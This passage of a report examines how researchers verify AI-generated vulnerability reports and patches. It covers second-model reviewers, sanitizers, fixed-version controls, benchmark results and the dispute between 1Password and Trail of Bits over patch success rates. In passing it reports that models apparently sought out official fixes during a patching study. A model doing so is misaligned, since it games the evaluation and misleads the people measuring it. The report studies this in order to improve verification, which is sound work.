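| Share of real flaws lost | Independent errors | Correlation 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must clear the code | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| Either can dismiss the flaw | 36% | 27% | 20% |

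A refuter thus mainly removes false alarms. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a Qwen3 model reviewed the findings of DeepSeek models and cut the false alarms on 130 harmless samples from 119 to 78. It could not recover flaws that the DeepSeek models had missed. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026), a verifier raised the median share of correct reports from 35% to 47%. The number of known flaws found did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the verifier discarded some real flaws.

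A second model can instead recheck code that the first model judged safe. *OpenAnt* sends some of the code that its first model classed as safe or protected to another pass, which has to try several attacks before concluding that there is no vulnerability. This is a better use of a reviewer when the concern is false reassurance. However, the simulated attacker works only through a browser and has no administrator's password, so this pass would not catch a flaw that needs local access if the first model missed it.

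### Different mistakes and shared blind spots

Some evidence suggests that different models find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer. Still, the two models' findings overlapped less (41%) than those of two sessions with the same model (52%). Most of the errors were not security flaws, so the size of the gain may not carry over to vulnerability research.

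Other flaws seem too hard for any model to find. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including its own specialised model, failed on some of the same vulnerability samples. In *MultiVer* (2026), a system with several agents still missed seven flaws in functions that appeared to make input safe but failed in edge cases. The check in the Android audio driver similarly misled both a model and a person. Replacing the reviewer is unlikely to help if the new one also finds the check convincing and doesn't look up the value's type.

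Two reviewers can also make the same mistake when both lack a fact needed to judge the code. If a build option disables a check, two models reading the same source file may both assume that the check runs. A second reviewer with the build settings could catch the error, even if it were the same model. Giving reviewers different information can therefore make their reviews more independent, as can using models from different companies.

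Showing a second reviewer the first one's conclusion can make the second review much less independent. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers that could see previous conclusions confirmed them. Liu and Gao instead had a model check each claim about the code in a separate call, then showed the auditing model which claims had failed. When the original claims included false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

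## What each check proves and what it misses

A second reviewer adds another opinion about the code. Researchers also use checks that don't depend on opinion, such as running the program, and habits that keep a model's answer from shaping their own. Each of these methods can settle only some claims, and only a few are supported by measurements.

| Habit | Error it catches | Error it lets through | Evidence that it helps |
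|---|---|---|---|
| Open every cited line | Invented functions, checks and locks | A deciding line that the explanation leaves out | Individual cases |
| Read the manual or library source at the right version | False or outdated contracts | Behaviour that depends on build options | Individual cases |
| Compile a fragment and print the value | Mistakes about types and sizes | Undefined behaviour, differences between machines | Experience |
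| Run under a sanitizer | Claimed memory errors that don't occur | Errors on untried inputs, a wrong account of the cause | Measured |
| Step through in a debugger | A wrong path or value on one run | Other runs, flaws that depend on timing | Experience |
| Trigger the flaw through the public interface | Flaws that only a test program can reach | Protections on the live system | Individual cases |
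| Repeat on a fixed version | Crashes with some other cause | A fix that hides the symptom | Common in benchmarks, benefit not measured |
| Ask again in a fresh session | Agreement with the user's hunch | Mistakes the model repeats | Measured indirectly |
| Write down one's own reading first | Anchoring on the model's answer | One's own mistakes | Correlations only |
| Set a time limit on a lead | A false lead that uses up the audit | A real flaw that is slow to reproduce | Experience |

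### Cited lines and manuals

Opening every cited line takes minutes and exposes many invented details. JFrog's researchers did this with the fake SQLite entries, and it would also have exposed the lock that Claude 3 Opus invented. The lines have to come from the release that the report names, because later edits can shift line numbers and make a correct citation look invented.

This check can't reveal a line that the explanation leaves out. Reading each cited function in full, and then its callers, would catch more of these omissions, but the researcher would then be redoing much of the audit.

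A library's source code shows what a function does in one release, while the manual shows what callers may rely on. Someone who read only curl's source would see that its HSTS list has no lock but would miss the manual's warning about threads. The manual's release matters too, because older copies don't have that warning.

### Running part of the code

Compiling a fragment works well for checking claims about the language. A few lines that print `sizeof(buf)` will show whether it is 64 or 8. But the fragment has to use the project's own types. In the Android audio driver with the check that a negative number could pass, `value` is a 64-bit `long`. If a researcher guessed `int` when writing the fragment, the attacker's number would normally become 17 before the check instead of after it, so the check would reject it and the code would look safe.

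A printed value also proves little if the operation that produced it is undefined. An overflowing multiplication of two 16-bit image dimensions may give the same result every time in a test build and still behave differently in an optimised release. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the overflow directly, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it from the result.

AddressSanitizer has a strong record as a filter for real bugs. Mozilla confirmed all of the more than 100 Firefox bugs that Anthropic selected with it. However, a clean run covers only the inputs someone tried, and the tool doesn't detect some kinds of bugs, such as data races. It also normally misses a write that runs from one field of a structure into the next.

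Flaws that depend on timing need repeated runs. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each reproducer ten times before they accept that a crash has gone. If a flaw shows itself in a share *q* of runs, ten clean runs in a row happen with probability

(1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>.

If each run has a probability *q* = 0.3 of triggering the flaw, ten runs will all miss it about 3% of the time, so ten clean runs are good evidence that it is absent. At *q* = 0.05 they will all miss it 60% of the time, so ten clean runs are very weak evidence. Le and colleagues count only crashes caused by the flaw in question, because a program may also exit with an error when its input is invalid.

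A debugger is better for checking claims about an execution path. The researcher stops the program at the supposedly flawed line and sees whether the input gets there and with what values. The reverse engineers interviewed in 2019 tested their guesses by tracing execution closely in this way. But one session covers only one run, and pausing a thread changes the timing, which can hide a race condition. Many debug builds also keep assertions that release builds drop, so the session may show a check that users' software lacks.

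A debugger session pasted into a report counts as a check only once someone repeats it. For example, the curl report about a stream dependency cycle showed registers filled with the letter A from a crash that never happened.

### The public interface and a control

A private test harness is a small program that calls an internal function directly, so it can pass values that no real caller would. A harness for the invented `read_tag` function could pass a length of 100 and crash it, even if the server's message parser drops every tag longer than 32 bytes. Sending the running server a message with a tag that long would reveal the parser's limit. XBOW recommends checks on the running system for this reason.

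A library's public interface is the set of functions it offers to applications, and a fair test has to call them in ways the manual allows. Checking whether a bug can be reached through that interface also rules out few findings when nearly every function is public. In an audit of the core library for Miden, a system that checks computations cryptographically, Trail of Bits found more than 400 places where the code should have validated its inputs better. All of them were reachable from the public interface, mostly because almost every procedure was public. Only one further finding was of high severity.

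A *control* is a run that should not show the flaw. XBOW's timing test on Z-Push used harmless requests as controls. When a fixed version exists, it is a better control because the researcher can keep the input the same and change only the code. Trail of Bits has published instructions for AI agents, called post-patch-validation, that require a check to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the patched one. A check that passes on both can't demonstrate a fix. The instructions also treat a failed build or a missing dependency as inconclusive, since an agent might otherwise mistake either for a successful reproduction.

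If the program crashes on both versions, the input may be triggering a different bug, or the fix may be incomplete, as Heelan's first Kerberos patch was. A newly discovered flaw has no fixed version, so the researcher has to use a harmless input or write a trial fix instead.

### What a crash is worth

Suppose 22% of a model's reports are true, the share in Heelan's smaller o3 experiment. Suppose also that testing a true report produces a crash 90% of the time, and testing a false one 5% of the time, perhaps because the test program has its own bug. The 90% and 5% are assumptions chosen for illustration. Out of 1,000 reports:

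| | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 220 | 780 |
| Crash | 198 | 39 |
| No crash | 22 | 741 |

A crash therefore raises the chance that a report is true to

198 / (198 + 39) ≈ 84%.

If true and false reports are equally well written, fluent prose doesn't change the chance that a report is true, which stays at 22%.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If 20% of tests on false reports produced a crash, the same crash would raise the chance only to 56%. An agent that writes its own reproducer could well exceed 5%, since *AnyPoC* found about half of coding agents' reproducers invalid. Repeating the test on a fixed version as a control would raise the chance to about 96% if it exposed 31 of the 39 false crashes and kept all the true ones.

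The crash makes it likely that a bug exists, but not that the bug is a vulnerability. In curl's November batch, which came with reproducers, only 5 of the 41 real problems were vulnerabilities. At that rate, the 84% chance of a bug becomes about a 10% chance of a vulnerability. Some tests do give evidence of a security consequence. XBOW's examples include checking whether a server makes an outbound request and whether an attacker can retrieve data that should be inaccessible. If the project's rules forbid outsiders to see that data, retrieving it is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a crash is.

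### Published triage procedures

Several projects and foundations now ask reporters to do this work before they send anything. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) supports open-source software for running services in data centres. Its advice to people who find bugs with AI, CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), amounts to the following procedure:

1. Give the scanner the project's latest threat model and its instructions for filing bugs, so that it doesn't report flaws that are out of scope.
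2. Have the agent write and test a full reproducer. If the model refuses to build an exploit, the reporter has to write it.
3. Confirm that the reproducer works and that it demonstrates a vulnerability, not just a bug.

Reports without a reproducer get low priority. This is less strict than the Linux kernel's rule, which requires a reproducer with every security report, and it leaves some room for real flaws that are hard to trigger. The threat model matters most when judging a flaw's security significance, because sanitizers and debuggers can't show what a project has decided to protect.

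Some teams check AI findings before sending them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Each project had an average of about 16 reports to work through instead of hundreds of leads.

These procedures seem sensible, but they are based mostly on experience. Nobody appears to have assigned similar projects to different reporting rules and counted the real flaws each rule accepted or rejected.

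### A patch as a test of an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation of a flaw by fixing the code it identifies as the cause. If the explanation is correct, the fix should stop the original crash and every other crash with the same cause, and ordinary inputs should still give the right results. If the fix stops only the original crash, the explanation probably described a symptom.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. One part of mruby, the compiler, translates a program into simpler instructions, and another part, the virtual machine, runs them. The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, works like this:

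1. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. With fewer, it passes them separately.
2. In one kind of assignment, two extra values bring 13 ordinary arguments up to 15. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13, but it waits until 14.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects an array. It treats an ordinary value as the array's address and reads memory it shouldn't.

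AddressSanitizer points to the virtual machine, where the bad read happens. An AI agent added a check there that the value is an array, and the reported crash stopped. But a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still crashed, because it goes through a different routine. If the first argument was a real array, the new check passed and mruby silently used the wrong arguments. The developers' patch corrected the compiler.

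Shen and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a benchmark of 213 tasks based on C and C++ flaws. They generated further inputs that crashed the flawed program but not a correctly repaired one, and ordinary inputs to compare the two programs' results. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which two of the best agents passed each test.

| Test of the patch | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
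|---|---|---|
| The supplied input no longer crashes | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| Related inputs don't crash either | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary behaviour is correct | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| All of these | 59.2 | 56.8 |

These rates are probably lower than they would be for typical bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Le and colleagues didn't select for this but found a similar gap on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the supplied crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the tests the developers added with their own fix in only 60.7%.

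A patch can fail the developers' tests even though it fixes the vulnerability. In PHP, `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a non-string value as a string. A cautious patch that raises an error whenever the two values aren't both strings stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests. But it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. The developers' new test catches this mistake, which concerns the function's intended behavior rather than the cause of the crash.

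A successful patch is also weaker evidence that a model's explanation is right if the model remembers the official fix. On an older benchmark of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own. A model could reproduce the right patch from memory and still explain the flaw wrongly. This matters less for a newly discovered flaw, because there is no official fix to remember.

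### Why 26% and 86% can both be true

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a pessimistic study of AI patching, and Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. The 1Password study, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six serious flaws in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. Each official fix involved several files, functions or code paths. The flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

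GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for every flaw, using nine prompts and three sets of working conditions. That makes 6,480 patches, of which the researchers excluded 400 because the model had apparently looked for the official fix. The company's summary, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the results for the other 6,080:

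| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Trail of Bits objects that two of the nine prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix, and that one set of conditions didn't let the model build or run the code. After removing those attempts, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute. It writes AI-assisted patches in a joint project with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper criticises one of them. Trail of Bits concedes that this criticism is correct.

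Both figures can be true because they measure different things on different sets of patches. The 26.0% figure is the rate of complete repairs across good and bad conditions, while the 86% figure is the rate at which patches stopped one known attack under good conditions. Trail of Bits says that stopping the attack doesn't establish a complete repair.

A rough calculation shows that the choice of patches can't explain the whole gap. Complete repairs made up 26.0% of 6,080 patches, or about 1,580. Even if all of them came from the 3,067 attempts under good conditions, they would make up only 52% of those attempts. So at least a third of the 3,067 blocked the exploit without being complete repairs by 1Password's grading. Trail of Bits doesn't give the share of complete repairs among the 3,067, which would have been the most useful figure in the dispute.

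Neither number is a good estimate of how often AI patches succeed in general. The average for complete repairs comes from six hand-picked flaws whose repair rates ranged from 3% to 60%, so another six could have given a very different result. Models also graded the patches, and their grading was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Trail of Bits found that 8% of verdicts on patches for one program, ActiveMQ, penalised an intended change, while the grader for Chrome passed many patches that left a use-after-free in place.

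In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research, and calls for a correction or retraction. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits but writes independently. 1Password updated the paper on October 26.

The Open Source Security Foundation takes a middle position in a guide to AI-assisted security work, announced on October 20 (OpenSSF, 2026). In the guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler notes that 1Password tested only complex flaws and that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. He gives more weight to Shen and colleagues' result of roughly half, and advises developers not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability. That advice seems right for difficult C and C++ flaws, though many ordinary bugs need only a small local change. Newer benchmarks such as *CWE-bench*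 (2026) avoid confusing a blocked exploit with a full repair by counting a patch only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour.

People also write incomplete fixes. Trail of Bits reviewed the first fixes that its clients' developers submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities, and 283 of those fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The developers knew their own software and had detailed reports, so this rate isn't fairly comparable with either figure for AI. But it does mean that an expert's failed patch doesn't prove the explanation behind it was wrong.

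On flaws as hard as those in 1Password's data, an AI-written patch is a weak test of the explanation it is based on. Models produced a complete repair in 31% of attempts when they had carefully vetted information, and in 15% when they had wrong information about the cause or the fix. As a rough estimate, a researcher who was 50% sure of an explanation should therefore be about 67% sure after a complete repair based on it (0.31 / (0.31 + 0.15) ≈ 0.67). A failed repair is almost no evidence against the explanation, since it lowers the figure only to about 45% (0.69 / (0.69 + 0.85) ≈ 0.45).

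### Asking again without the hypothesis

A fresh session has no record of what the researcher suspects. It makes sense to leave the suspicion out of the new prompt too, because an earlier verdict in the prompt can sway a model's answer about the same code. To keep the prompt neutral, the researcher can ask what the function does with a length supplied by the sender, rather than why it overflows.

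The 1Password study indirectly measures how reliable a fresh session is. Each model graded its own patches in a new session with a separate prompt, and human reviewers checked some of the grades. According to Trail of Bits, the model's and reviewer's grades matched in 87.7% of the reviewed cases on whether the patch fixed the original flaw, but in only 70.5% on whether it added new bugs. Their full verdicts, which had five possible outcomes, matched in 65.9%.

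A new session can also repeat an old mistake. The official fix for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error, and 248 of the models' patches had the same error. The automated grader caught it in only 24 of them. The grader used the official fix as its standard of correctness, which may have made the error look right. Using a different model for the second session changes which mistakes recur, but doesn't remove the ones the models share.

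One disagreement between sessions doesn't prove much either, because o3 reported no bug in most of Heelan's runs on code that had one. The new answer is most useful when it names a specific line or condition that the first answer didn't mention, because the researcher can then check it.

### One's own reading, and when to stop

Researchers who write down their own reading of the code first can compare it with the model's answer. For a suspected overflow, three short notes would be enough, covering where the length comes from, what limits it and what code calls the function. If the model's answer then includes a claim that nothing limits the length, a researcher who noted a limit has a reason to reread the code.

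There is little evidence that forming your own answer before consulting the model helps. In the dermatology experiment, physicians recorded their own answers before they saw the assistant's, and some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped. In the reverse engineering experiment, people who named functions themselves after reading a summary tended to understand more, but the best performers usually asked the model about a function the first time they visited it, so waiting to ask isn't clearly better.

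A time limit keeps one lead from taking up a whole audit, and the right length depends on what else the researcher could be doing. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who varied how much money agents could spend on each patch. Codex solved 59.2% of tasks with a $5 limit and 61.5% with a $15 limit, and raising the limit further made no difference. That supports stopping an agent early on a patch it can't complete, but a person following a lead may behave quite differently.

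A test that produces no crash is stronger evidence against some types of flaw than others. Under the rates assumed earlier, such a test lowers the chance that a report is true from 22% to about 3%. For a flaw that depends on timing, a true report might crash in only 21% of tests, roughly the rate at which one model reproduced known kernel flaws of that kind. A test without a crash then lowers the chance only to 19%. The researcher should record such a lead as "not reproduced" rather than false, because the test hasn't shown that the code is safe. The notes should also list the inputs and builds tried, so that someone with a better test can return to the lead.
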